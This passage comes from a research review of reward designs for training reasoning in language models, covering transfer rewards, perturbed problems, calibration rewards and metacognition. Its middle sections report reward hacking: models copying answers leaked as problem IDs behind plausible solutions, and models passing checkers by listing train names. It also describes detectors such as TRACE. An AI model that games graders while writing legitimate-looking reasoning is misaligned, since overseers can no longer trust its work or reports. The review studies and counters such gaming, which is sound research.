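RLTR beat the outcome reward everywhere, though often not by much. On MATH-500, the gain with 64 votes is 2.0 points (the 3.6 points in the abstract is the gain with 16 votes). The single-attempt gain is 0.8 points, or only 0.2 if one uses the 76.8% accuracy reported for the outcome-trained model in another table. The AIME set has 30 problems and the AMC set has 40, so the voting gains amount to less than one problem on AIME and about two on AMC. RLTR also learned faster. It reached 76.2% on MATH-500 after 40 training steps, while training with the outcome reward took 100, and each RLTR step took only about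 7% more computation.

RLTR seems to make a model's attempts agree on the right answer more than it improves each attempt. The clearest example is a Llama model, which had lower single-attempt accuracy with RLTR than with outcome training (45.0% versus 50.0%) but higher 64-vote accuracy (63.4% versus 59.8%). For that model, the outcome reward would be the better choice for someone who can run only one attempt per question.

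The choice of receiver mattered more than it should have if the reward favoured reasoning that any competent reader could use. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model received the Qwen generator's traces, single-attempt accuracy on MATH-500 ended at 74.0%, below the outcome-trained model. With a Qwen receiver half that size, it ended at 77.6%. So part of what the generator learned may be a way of writing that suits other Qwen models.

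On the circle puzzle, RLTR can do worse than the outcome reward, which treated the two solvers equally. A receiver that reads "1, 2, 4, 8, so each new point doubles the count" will continue to 16, so the doubling rollout earns 1.1. If a receiver given a half-finished derivation miscounts the chords or crossings one time in five, derivations earn 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9 on average. RLTR would then train the model to use doubling instead of deriving the count.

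The labels in *Math-Shepherd* have the same weakness, because they too depend on whether continuations succeed. RLTR can also miss late errors, because the receiver may not be given the part of the trace that contains them. If an error comes 80% of the way through a trace, the cut falls after it only one time in six, and the receiver is never given the last tenth of the trace.

To make the reward stricter, a trainer could give the receiver the trace for five points and ask it about six. The doubling trace would lead it to the wrong answer, 32, while the derivation would help it find the correct one, 31. This would combine both kinds of transfer, but someone would have to supply a changed problem with a known answer.

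### When early success is a warning sign

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) also cuts traces short, but treats early success as evidence of cheating. Its method, TRACE, is designed for models that exploit a flaw in the grading while writing a trace that looks legitimate. Like the first measure of Yu and colleagues, TRACE makes the model answer immediately at a series of cuts, but it records how often the answer would earn the reward. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of these success rates, which is roughly the average reward over all the cuts. If the forced answers succeed 0%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the time at five evenly spaced cuts, the average is 0.40. A model that could give the rewarded answer from the start would score close to 1.

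To test this, the researchers put loopholes in training problems. In one version, the correct answer appeared before the question, labeled as the problem's ID number. Models learned to copy it and write plausible solutions to go with it. The researchers confirmed the copying by putting a wrong number there and checking whether the model then failed.

They measured detection with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a detector catches most of the cheating and produces few false positives. When one model answered mathematics questions with and without the loophole, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0. A 72-billion-parameter model that read the full traces levelled off near 0.7, mostly by detecting logical errors. On programming tasks, TRACE scored about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the traces scored below 0.1.

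RLTR and TRACE can both be right, because they allow different things after a trace is cut short. RLTR lets another model continue the reasoning, so success may mean that the partial trace contained a useful idea, whereas TRACE forces an immediate answer, so success means that the model already had it. Suppose a trace stops after "each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses". A forced answer might well be wrong, but another model could do the remaining counting, and that combination is a good sign. If a forced answer is right after the first sentence of a solution to a hard problem, the rest of the trace probably wasn't needed, and it is reasonable to ask where the answer came from.

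A model can also reach an answer early without cheating. The problem may be easy for it, or it may have finished the work and used the rest of the trace for checks. Qu and colleagues even reward traces for making progress early. TRACE flags a response when its score exceeds the model's average before training, on the assumption that the model wasn't cheating then. A model that has legitimately improved at a type of problem may also reach more answers early, so a high score is a reason to investigate, not proof of cheating. One way to investigate is to change whatever the suspected shortcut relies on and see whether the model fails, as Wang and colleagues do when they plant a wrong number.

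RLTR needs a similar precaution, because the receiver can copy the answer if the part of the trace before the cut already states it. The receiver's success would then provide no evidence about the reasoning.

### Four tests on changed problems

In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues draw on research into human learning to propose four tests of a real reasoning ability. It should carry over to problems that look different but have the same structure, be unaffected by irrelevant changes, combine with other abilities, and stay consistent with them. The circle puzzle can illustrate each one.

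| Property | Changed puzzle | Correct answer | Answer by doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural transfer | Cut a round cake along every line joining six candles on its rim. How many pieces can there be at most? | 31 | 32 |
| Robustness | Ask about five points again, but make the circle red and twice as wide. | 16 | 16 |
| Composition | A coin toss decides between five and six points. What is the expected greatest number of regions? | 23.5 | 24 |
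| Consistency | For six points, also give the number of chords and crossings. | 15, 15 and 31 | 15, 15 and 32, which can't all be true |

Doubling passes the robustness test, so passing one test is weak evidence of passing the others. This matters for training because the easiest changes to generate are often the irrelevant ones.

Kargupta and colleagues also suggest generating training problems on which rigid methods fail. For example, a model that has practised reasoning forward from the facts could then train on problems that require working backward from the goal. They did not test the idea, but several other groups have trained or tested models on changed problems.

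### Training on changed names and numbers

The closest parallel to the circle puzzle is an experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). In each problem, the model is given descriptions of some trains, told which ones go east, and asked for a rule, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The ordinary checker accepts any answer that gives the right direction for every train in the problem. Some models passed the check by listing the trains by name, without explaining why any of them go east.

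Helff and colleagues test for this by renaming every train and car while keeping the colours and other attributes the same, so a rule about red cars still works but a list of names doesn't. On 1,000 problems, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the ordinary check but failed the renamed one, and GPT-5 nano gave 368. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning setting and more than 80 at its highest, mostly on the hardest problems. More thinking time evidently gave it more chances to find the loophole.

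The models without this kind of reinforcement learning, such as GPT-4o, never used the trick. This suggests that the training caused it but doesn't establish that, partly because Helff and colleagues had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. Two of the open Olmo models also had such training but never listed names. A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, one rewarded by the ordinary checker and the other by the renamed copy. With the ordinary checker, a gap between the two scores opened about halfway through training and grew to about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed copy, the gap stayed near zero.

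So a better check of the answer removed a reasoning shortcut without anyone scoring the trace. But renaming only catches answers that depend on names. If every eastbound train happens to have a short car, a rule about short cars fits the original and the renamed copy equally well, even if the real pattern is about colour. Similarly, relabelling the five points on the circle would never catch the solver who doubles, because that requires changing the number of points.

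*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made changing the numbers in word problems a well-known test, and found that models lost accuracy on altered versions of primary-school problems. *AdaR* (Lai, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of alteration to create training data. A large language model converts a solved problem into a template with blanks for its numbers, and into a program that computes the answer. The program must reproduce the original answer. Other software then picks new numbers, up to six times as large as the old ones, and the program calculates the new answer. Another check removes impossible problems, such as selecting 20 items from a set of 10.

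The reward is still an ordinary outcome reward. The table compares the accuracy of AdaR with that of the same kind of training on ordinary problems, first on the standard *GSM-Symbolic* set and then on its hardest version. Both used 9,000 problems.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary problems | AdaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 74.3% / 52.4% | 81.3% / 64.7% | 89.7% / 73.2% |
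| DeepSeekMath-7B | 61.7% / 29.4% | 74.8% / 40.0% | 76.6% / 42.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 60.0% / 24.9% | 67.1% / 25.2% | 74.0% / 30.3% |

Every model did better with the changed problems, although the gain for DeepSeekMath was small. For the circle puzzle, this kind of training would add questions about six, seven or eight points, where doubling fails.

Part of AdaR's gain came from more accurate calculation rather than better reasoning. Lai and colleagues tested the Qwen model separately on writing a program to solve a problem and on executing a program it was given. Ordinary training lowered its score for writing programs from 75.2% to 69.5% and raised its score for executing them from 54.9% to 68.5%. AdaR raised the two scores to 81.0% and 90.8%, so compared with ordinary training it improved calculation by 22.3 points and the choice of method by 11.5. Writing code is an imperfect measure of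 method, since the training problems asked for written solutions. Still, the result suggests a second explanation for why models lose accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* when the numbers change. The usual explanation is that they memorised the old solution, but they may also have the right method and make mistakes with unfamiliar numbers.

### Problems where the familiar method fails

Changing only the numbers in a problem leaves the method the same, so a solver who has memorised the formula for the circle puzzle passes every such test. A harder test changes the problem so that the memorised method no longer works. With six equally spaced points, for example, the formula gives 31 but the true count is 30. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) contains 279 difficult competition problems, each with a simple alteration for comparison and a hard one that calls for a different solution. All the models tested did worse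 on the hard alterations, and many of their errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking whether it still applied.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) goes further and changes the rules of mathematics within a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a rule that the original problem relied on, invented a contrary one, and wrote a new solution based on it. Fine-tuned models tended to ignore the invented rule and use what they had learned before. However, the published examples were chosen to illustrate failures. A model that resists a false rule also isn't necessarily reasoning badly, so a fair test has to make very clear that the new rule applies.

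Outcome rewards look better in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), a study of questions about what characters in a story believe or want. The researchers made small edits that should reverse the answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". In two comparisons, models trained to imitate examples lost 17.1 and 14.1 percentage points of accuracy, while models trained by reinforcement learning lost 7.9 and 4.7. Most of the remaining errors by the reinforcement-learning models came from edits that left the right answer unclear. At least on these stories, rewarding only the answer was therefore less likely than imitation to produce brittle reasoning.

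*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) shows that a model can learn a sound method and then abandon it. Pang and Wang gave a model the code of a function and one of its outputs and, in training, asked for two inputs that would produce that output. A solver can work backward through the function or try whole inputs one by one, methods they call derivation and enumeration. Enumeration is impractical for long inputs, because there are 10,000 strings of four digits and ten billion strings of ten.

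After training with an outcome reward on outputs of four to six digits, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved about 90% of problems with new functions of the same difficulty and used derivation 85% of the time. On three harder sets of problems, with longer outputs or functions that change the length of the input, its use of derivation fell below 50%. It solved only 6% of the hardest set. It often tried one input after another until it ran out of space.

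A process reward might not have prevented this. The fault appeared only on problems outside the training set, so a judge reading the training traces would have found sound derivations in most of them and had little to correct. Pang and Wang got better results by replacing half of the training set with functions for which every output has exactly one possible input. These tasks were no closer to the harder tests and not clearly more difficult, but they nearly doubled the use of derivation on the harder problems and raised accuracy considerably.

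Choosing the right method still did not guarantee a correct answer. With three single-input tasks for every ordinary one, the model used derivation most often, but it was less accurate than with equal numbers of each. It made more mistakes in carrying out the method, and it had less practice at finding several solutions to one problem.

Restricting the digits that could appear in the solution also increased derivation, as did cutting the maximum response length from 8,000 tokens to 5,000. The lower limit worked against enumeration, the poor method here, because enumeration is long. In the circle puzzle, however, a length penalty favours the shortcut, because doubling is short. Whether brevity encourages sound reasoning therefore depends on which method takes more text.

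Pang and Wang explain their results with a theorem that outcome training credits each token by how much it raises the chance of success. This credit is similar to Setlur and colleagues' progress score. The theorem helps explain how an outcome reward can favour an efficient method, but on the five-point question the doubling step also earns such credit.

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit with an older benchmark, *OMEGA*, for methods the models had never practised. They trained small Qwen models on problems that a familiar method solves, and tested them on related problems that need a new idea. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words it can form from three c's, two a's and two t's, working case by case. In the test problem, it must count the words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The quick solution is to count all 3ⁿ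 words and subtract the three that use only one letter.

Training greatly improved accuracy on harder versions of some familiar problems. On one type of logic puzzle, accuracy rose by 53 points at a difficulty above anything in the training set. But accuracy mostly stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea. On one task about matrices, practice with one method raised accuracy on the familiar version by 56 points but lowered it on the unfamiliar version from 70% to 40%.

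### From brittleness to new proofs

In the summer of 2025, a wider argument about brittleness centred on *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues. They gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle in increasing sizes and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size. Critics replied that the test confused reasoning with writing out long answers. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs between pegs. Moving 15 discs takes at least 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to list even if they knew the procedure. Some of the river-crossing puzzles also had no solution.

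These objections don't explain away every such result. Sun and colleagues checked that solutions to their problems would fit within the models' limits, and the accuracy of four leading models from early 2025 still fell to near zero as difficulty rose. They also looked at DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on one of the matrix tasks. As the matrices grew, the share of the trace devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and guesses about the answer took up more of the trace. The remaining calculations were more accurate than before. As in Pang and Wang's experiment, the model seems to have given up a method it could carry out.

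All of this evidence about collapse comes from small or outdated models. In 2026, AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics. They had no existing solutions to recall, and expert mathematicians had tried the familiar approaches for years. The general claim that such systems can only match familiar patterns is therefore false.

These proofs are compatible with the weaker claim that a system capable of original reasoning will still take a shortcut when the grading permits it. Ren and colleagues' audit found shortcuts in the correct answers of leading 2026 models, and GPT-5 mini listed train names most often when it had the most time to think. An open problem gives less opportunity for shortcuts because the answer is a proof. A computer checking a formal proof verifies every step, so the equivalent of "each new point doubles the count" would fail even if the theorem were true.

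In formal mathematics, then, an outcome reward already requires sound reasoning in the finished proof, though not in the trace that led to it. The companies have not disclosed how they trained the systems that produced the 2026 results. They may have used rewards for checked proofs, scores for the reasoning, carefully varied problems or all of these, so we can't yet tell from the proofs which kind of reward was responsible for them.

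## Rewarding a model for monitoring its own reasoning

Suppose a model answers the five-point circle puzzle and adds that it is 60% sure. Anyone with an answer key can check remarks like this over many questions, because about 60% of the answers given with that confidence should be right. If the model instead adds, "Let me reconsider whether this approach makes sense," nothing that happens later makes the sentence true or false, so a judge can only decide whether it resembles what a careful reasoner would write.

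Rewards for self-monitoring differ in how much they depend on remarks of the second kind. Rewards that compare a model's statements about itself with later events are harder to earn by imitation.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues proposed a simple reward for accurate confidence in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

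reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of error in probability forecasts.

Take a model that gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time. If it states 0.6, it earns 0.84 when it is right and −0.36 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.36. If it states 0.9, it earns 0.99 or −0.81, and the average drops to 0.27. More generally, if p is the true chance of success,

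average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term disappears when the model's stated confidence equals its true chance of being correct, so reporting confidence honestly gives the highest reward. The first term grows with accuracy, so solving more problems also raises the reward.

Without the correctness term, the reward would depend only on the Brier score, and a model could avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Under the full reward, this trick earns 0, and an honest attempt earns more on average whenever it has some chance of success. A logarithmic penalty would bring the problem back. With an even chance of success, an honest attempt would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19 on average, which is worse than failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues prove their result for penalties with an upper limit, which the Brier score has and the logarithmic penalty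 doesn't.

The reward also encourages a model to tell hard questions from easy ones. Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. If it states a confidence of 0.6 every time, it is well calibrated overall and earns an average reward of 0.36. If it states 0.9 on the easier half and 0.3 on the harder half, it earns 0.45.

Damani and colleagues report that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while ordinary outcome training made calibration worse. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, object that a low confidence estimate takes the model extra time to produce and often gives the user only a warning they can't act on. That objection is fair for a chatbot answering a casual question, but weaker where the user can pass the question to an expert or a stronger model.

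A bigger limitation for this report's subject is that the reward depends on the answer and not the reasoning. On the five-point question, a solver who doubles and claims certainty earns 1.0. A solver who doubles but states a confidence of 0.5, because four cases are weak support for a rule, earns 0.75. Training on this question alone would therefore discourage the better self-assessment. The reward can teach a model to distrust a bad habit like extrapolating from a few cases, but only if the training set contains many questions on which the habit fails. If extrapolating gives the right answer half the time, for example, certainty earns 0 on average and a confidence of 0.5 earns 0.25.

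A higher reward also doesn't prove that self-monitoring has improved, since better accuracy alone can raise the reward. Psychologists separate self-monitoring from accuracy with the M-ratio, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey as a person's ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, divided by their ability at the task itself. Researchers have begun to apply similar measures to language models.

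### Predicting one's own attempts

A model can predict other things about its own work. Kim, Jang and Yang (2025), in *Meta-Awareness Enhances Reasoning Models*, reward three such predictions with a method called MASA. For each training problem, the model writes sixteen solutions. In response to a separate prompt, it also writes sixteen sets of predictions about how long a correct solution will be, what share of its attempts will succeed, and which mathematical concepts will help. A program compares the predictions with the solutions, so the method needs no judge:

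prediction reward = (length score + difficulty score + concept score) / 3

The length score is 1 if the predicted length falls between the lengths of the shortest and longest correct solutions, and 0 otherwise. The difficulty score is 0.01 raised to the power of the error in the predicted success rate. An exact prediction scores 1, an error of 0.1 scores 0.63, and an error of 0.5 scores 0.1. The concept score is the share of the listed concepts that appear in more correct solutions than incorrect ones. It ignores concepts that the problem mentions, because the model could copy those.

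The concept score is the crudest of the three because it compares counts, not rates. If only four of the sixteen attempts succeed, a concept that appears in all four successes and five of the twelve failures scores nothing, although it is clearly associated with success. On an easy problem, where most attempts succeed, almost any common concept scores. In the circle puzzle, "doubling" would probably count as useful.

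Kim and colleagues apply the prediction reward only to the predictions and reward the solutions only for correct answers. This is a sensible precaution because, if solutions also earned a reward for matching the predictions, a model could earn that reward by predicting failure and then giving a wrong answer.

The abstract's 19.3% gain for Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME is relative. Accuracy rose from 22.2% with an outcome reward to 26.5% with MASA, a difference of between one and two problems out of thirty. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, it rose from 51.0% to 54.2%. The larger Qwen3-14B gained less, from 56.7% to 58.1%. The method also helped slightly on all thirteen benchmarks in logic, science and programming, even though the training problems were mathematical. Average accuracy in science, for example, rose from 58.5% to 59.5%.

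The comparison isn't quite even, because the predictions are about 36% as long as the solutions, so MASA generates about a third more text at each training step. Kim and colleagues report that extra training steps did little for the model without MASA, so the additional text is a less likely explanation for the gain. Still, better accuracy doesn't show that the model uses its self-knowledge while solving a problem, since practice at listing useful concepts might improve its solutions directly.

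A second version of the method gives better evidence that the predictions are useful, because training uses them. After 120 of the 314 training steps, the model starts making its predictions before it solves each problem. If the predictions agree closely that it will nearly always succeed or nearly always fail, training skips the problem, since a group of identical rewards would teach the model nothing. Training also cuts off any solution that grows to more than twice the predicted length. Because the early predictions were unstable, this version also trains the model to imitate its best ones, with the true success rates and lengths filled in. It reached the accuracy of ordinary training 1.28 times as fast.

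Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback also uses a model's self-predictions in training, where they rescale the updates. Errors in self-assessment matter more here because they can change how much the model learns from an attempt, as well as what it reports about the attempt.

MASA shares the main weakness of the calibration reward. If a model predicts that it will answer the five-point question correctly in twelve of sixteen attempts, and it does, it gets full marks for predicting difficulty, even if half of the correct answers come from doubling. It has predicted its results accurately without identifying any flaw in its method. A trainer could make the prediction harder by asking the model how it would do with six points and then testing it.

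### Grading written plans and reflections

*Metacognition as Reward* has the model write out its metacognition for a judge to grade. Each response begins with a numbered list of the facts, rules and constraints that the problem calls for, followed by a plan. The model then reasons and answers. If it gets stuck, it can insert a "lookback", in which it states what information is missing and then tries to recall or derive it. The reward has three parts:

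reward = (k + r) / n + a × (1 − 0.3s) + c

Here n is the number of knowledge units the problem requires, k is the number in the model's initial list, and r is the number the model recovers later through a lookback. The judge estimates a, which measures from 0 to 1 how consistently the reasoning follows the stated plan. The judge also sets s to 1 if the model reached its answer by bypassing the plan, and to 0 otherwise. As before, c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

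Counting recovered knowledge at the same rate as initial knowledge is a good choice, because a model gains nothing by leaving out a fact and pretending to remember it later. But the formula doesn't penalize irrelevant or false items, so a long list is safer than a short one.

The plan score is more doubtful as a measure of metacognition. It rewards a model for following its plan, whether or not the plan was any good. Suppose the circle puzzle has four knowledge units, and the doubling solver lists one of them, plans to find the pattern and extend it, and does so. It earns 0.25 + 1 + 1 = 2.25. A solver that lists all four units and derives the formula, but makes an arithmetic slip at the end, earns 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A solver that sees halfway through that its plan is failing and switches to a better one could lose points, even though changing course is half of what psychologists mean by metacognition.

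The knowledge score does separate the two solvers, because only the derivation uses the facts about chords and crossings. But this part of the reward is much like the problem-specific marking schemes described earlier. GPT-5.1 wrote the required units for each of about 32,000 training problems in science and medicine.

The table gives average accuracy on ten science and medical benchmarks. Training with the outcome reward used the same algorithm, DAPO, which is a variant of the group-relative update.

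| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Metacognition reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 60.5% | 61.0% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 64.6% | 65.0% | 67.6% |

For the 9-billion-parameter model, the two rewards differed most on FrontierScience, where graders use rubrics. Its score fell from 42.4% to 39.0% with the outcome reward and rose to 50.0% with the metacognition reward. The metacognition reward also helped outside the training subjects. This model gained between 8 and 9 points over its untrained version on the AIME competitions of 2024, 2025 and 2026, though both models lost a little on two logic benchmarks.

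Removing one part of the reward at a time showed that the part for correct answers mattered no more than the other two. The 9-billion-parameter model scored 67.6% on science with the full reward, 65.6% without the plan score, 66.0% without the knowledge score, and 66.5% without the correctness reward. On the medical benchmarks, removing any one part lowered the result by 0.9 to 1.5 points. Training on the plan and knowledge scores alone therefore did better than training on correct answers alone, which gave 64.1% on science and 66.4% on medicine.

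The results may mean that metacognition is very good to reward. They may also reflect the knowledge units, which carry information from GPT-5.1, a stronger model, that the outcome reward lacked. A control could separate these explanations by crediting the same units wherever they appeared in an ordinary trace, with no list, plan or lookback. The gain on science also depended on the judge, at 3.8 points with the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 2.1 points with an untrained copy of the 9-billion-parameter model.

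*Metacognition as Reward* also reports that the reasoning process improved. On three sets of questions about long documents, knowledge scores rose by an average of 17.2 points and plan scores by 10.7. But the same judge gave both the training rewards and these scores, and the untrained model had never practised the required format. The 9.8-point rise in correct answers on the same questions is more informative, because the questions have reference answers.

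*RLVMR* (2025) rewards a similar display in AI agents, but bases the reward more on what happens during the task. The agent tags its steps as planning, exploration or reflection, and fixed rules decide which tagged steps earn a bonus on top of the reward for finishing the task. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 83.6% of the hardest unseen tasks in the study's simulated environments. How easily an agent can fake the behaviour depends on the rules. Rewarding every passage tagged "reflection" would lead the agent to produce many such passages. Giving the bonus only when the agent has just failed and then tries something different at least requires a change in behaviour, although the new action could be just as bad.

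### Learning to judge reasoning before being rewarded for answers

Li, Zhou and colleagues worry that a model trained to express doubt or refuse questions may learn only the outward behaviour. Their method, Cognitive Pairwise Training, teaches the model to compare reasoning traces before reinforcement learning. The model learns by imitating a teacher's written comparisons, not from a reward.

The researchers collected traces on 8,556 mathematics problems from three sizes of Qwen3. They paired some traces from the same model and others from different models. In a third group, they paired a correct trace from a smaller model with an incorrect one from a larger model, so that the student couldn't rely on the larger model's style as a sign of quality. The teacher, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, compared each pair eight times for correctness, logical consistency, clarity and efficiency. It could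 choose either trace, rate both good, or rate both bad. The researchers kept the 85% of pairs on which at least five of the eight verdicts agreed, and trained the student on about 70,000 comparisons. They then trained it on about 9,500 worked solutions and gave it ordinary outcome training in mathematics.

They tested whether this helped the model recognise unanswerable questions. The prompt didn't mention declining. The table below gives average mathematics accuracy, then the abstention score, which is an F1 score from 0 to 100 for declining the unanswerable questions and no others. The middle column shows a control model that saw about 80,000 worked solutions instead of the comparisons. All the models then had outcome training.

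| Model | Standard training | More worked solutions | Trace comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 67.2% / 60.8 | 65.9% / 64.4 | 69.4% / 66.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.4% / 61.7 | 60.0% / 66.3 | 60.6% / 66.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 54.2% / 58.6 | 54.2% / 67.0 | 55.8% / 64.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 21.6% / 45.4 | 29.9% / 57.4 | 21.8% / 56.5 |

The comparisons improved both figures for every model relative to standard training, but they clearly beat the control only at 14 billion parameters. More worked solutions gave a better abstention score at 4 billion and better results on both tests for Llama. Much of the improvement in self-monitoring may therefore come from more practice at mathematics, at least in small models.

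The comparisons did reduce a side effect of outcome training, which lowered the abstention scores of the models with standard preparation by 1.2, 1.6, 2.6 and 14.9 points, from the largest model to the smallest. With trace comparisons, the changes were +0.6, −0.2, −0.5 and −4.9. The declines make sense because outcome training in mathematics never rewards a model for saying that a question has no answer.

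Another experiment shows a drawback of directly rewarding visible signs of self-monitoring. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 23,000 examples of declining unanswerable questions, mixed with ordinary solutions. It scored higher on abstention than a model that had learned to compare reasoning traces, but it also declined many questions it could have answered. It got 76.7% of the answerable questions right, compared with 85.2% for the other model.

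Li, Zhou and colleagues also looked at whether the reasoning had improved. The teacher compared traces from the 14-billion-parameter models with and without comparison training. Both traces in a pair were for the same problem, and their answers were either both right or both wrong. Among the pairs where the teacher picked a winner, it chose the model with comparison training in 64.6% of those with wrong answers and 49.9% of those with right answers. So the training seems to have made failed attempts more orderly, with fewer unsupported jumps to a conclusion. The teacher's choices showed no such improvement when the answer was right, as in the circle puzzle.

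### What goes with success in 192,000 traces

All of these methods rest on an assumption about which habits of self-monitoring are worth encouraging. Li, Kargupta and colleagues looked for such habits in 192,709 traces from 18 models. GPT-4.1 marked the passages that showed any of 28 elements of reasoning, such as verification, backtracking, or self-awareness, which here means assessing one's own knowledge and abilities. The researchers then calculated how strongly each element was associated with a correct answer. They also collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

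The results for self-monitoring depend on the measure. An earlier version of the study found evaluation, or assessment of how the reasoning is going, in 53.5% of the model traces. Its association with success was only 0.031 on a logarithmic scale, which means the two occurred together just 2% or 3% more often than if they had been unrelated. A later version examines how models divide their effort within a trace, and found that verification of individual steps was 71% lower and evaluation 44% lower in traces that led to wrong answers. The presence of evaluation is therefore only weakly related to success, but the amount of checking seems to differ between successful and failed traces.

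Backtracking shows the opposite pattern. On algorithmic problems, where a fixed procedure gives the answer, the most typical sequence of elements in model traces ended with backtracking and then self-awareness, and both were associated with failure. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no association, backtracking scored −0.173 and self-awareness −0.072.

Metacognitive elements also took up more of people's reasoning when the answer was wrong (25%) than when it was right (17%), mainly because people made more remarks about themselves, such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Their reasoning was less coherent when they were wrong. Model traces stayed coherent either way, and the difference in coherence between right and wrong answers was less than a quarter as large as in people. The researchers suggest that models produce locally consistent text by default, which hides failures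 from anyone reading the trace.

### Why an association with success doesn't justify a reward

Li, Kargupta and colleagues suggest that developers could use these associations to shape rewards, partly to keep a model's strategies diverse. The simplest version would reward elements that go with success and penalize those that go with failure. Backtracking is one example of where this could go wrong.

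Suppose that backtracking makes no difference on easy problems and doubles the success rate on hard ones. Models also backtrack far more often on hard problems. A researcher who looks at 100 attempts of each kind might find the following numbers of right answers:

| Problems | With backtracking | Without backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 of 10 | 81 of 90 |
| Hard | 32 of 80 | 4 of 20 |
| All | 41 of 90 (46%) | 85 of 110 (77%) |

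Backtracking never hurts in this example, but it is correlated with failure across all attempts. Penalizing backtracking based on the bottom row would lower the success rate on hard problems.

The group-relative update removes some of this problem because it compares attempts at the same question. But some of those attempts go better than others, and a model has reason to backtrack only when it has made a mistake. If it notices half of its mistakes and repairs half of those, the attempts with backtracking will still succeed less often than the ones with no mistakes. The useful comparison is between a flawed attempt with backtracking and the same attempt without it. Similarly, self-doubt among the people in the study was associated with wrong answers, but saying "I am not good at this" when about to get a question wrong is accurate monitoring, and a penalty would teach people to keep quiet.

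A positive association with correct answers can also be misleading. Models may verify more when a problem offers something easy to verify, in which case the same feature of the problem leads to both the checks and the right answers. The associations also come from traces produced without a reward for including these elements. Rewarding verification gives the model an incentive to write verification passages even when there is nothing to check, and the association might not hold for those passages.

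To find out whether a reasoning habit helps, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers improve. For backtracking, they could stop a model at a mistake, make it go back in half of the continuations and carry on in the other half, and compare the results. Even a clear benefit would support rewarding backtracking only when the model has made a mistake.

### Prompting models to follow successful patterns

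Li, Kargupta and colleagues ran one experiment of this kind, using prompts instead of rewards. For each type of problem, they extracted the sequence of elements most strongly associated with success. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to turn that sequence into instructions, which they placed before the problem. The instructions for a dilemma are to identify the conflicting values, generate possible resolutions, and then work out what follows from each. They tested fifteen models on eleven types of problem, with 50 problems of each type. Half were problems the model had originally solved.

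The instructions helped strong models and hurt weak ones. The five most accurate models went from 59.0% to 64.3% on average, and the middle five hardly changed. The five least accurate lost 3.6 points on average, and one small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, lost 13.1. The researchers suggest that following a plan with several phases is demanding in itself, and that small models can't do it while also solving a problem. Rewarding a fixed structure might have the same drawback, but it would at least let the model practise the structure, which a prompt doesn't.

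For the strong models, the gain was 9.7 points on ill-structured problems (such as designs, case analyses and dilemmas), 18.8 points on dilemmas alone, and only 1.2 points on algorithmic problems. Dilemmas have no verifiable answer, so the grader compared each response with a reference written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which also wrote the instructions. Part of the gain on dilemmas could therefore come from responses that resemble Claude's more closely.

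On ill-structured problems, people kept track of their goals and their own limits more than on well-structured ones, and checked their reasoning about as much. Models did all three less. Li, Kargupta and colleagues think that models learned to monitor themselves through training on verifiable answers, and so do it mainly where they can recompute an answer. Rewards for accurate self-assessment will have trouble closing this gap, because the calibration reward and MASA also rely on verifiable answers.

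Developers can check some of a model's predictions about itself without an answer key. For example, a developer could ask a model how likely it is to give the same recommendation on a second attempt, or when given one more fact about the case, and then run that attempt. This would let developers check a model's self-assessment on subjects such as family quarrels and policy design. However, a model can give consistent advice, and accurately predict that it will, even when the advice is bad.

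## How well automatic judges detect flawed reasoning

Many of the rewards described so far depend on a judge that can tell good reasoning from bad. A developer who uses such a judge in training needs to know how often it accepts flawed reasoning and how often it rejects sound reasoning.

### What a judge has to get right

A judge grading the doubling solution to the circle puzzle should identify "each new point doubles the count" as the first error, without flagging the correct counts before it. It should ignore style, because the doubling solution is short and tidy, and a sound derivation may be long-winded.

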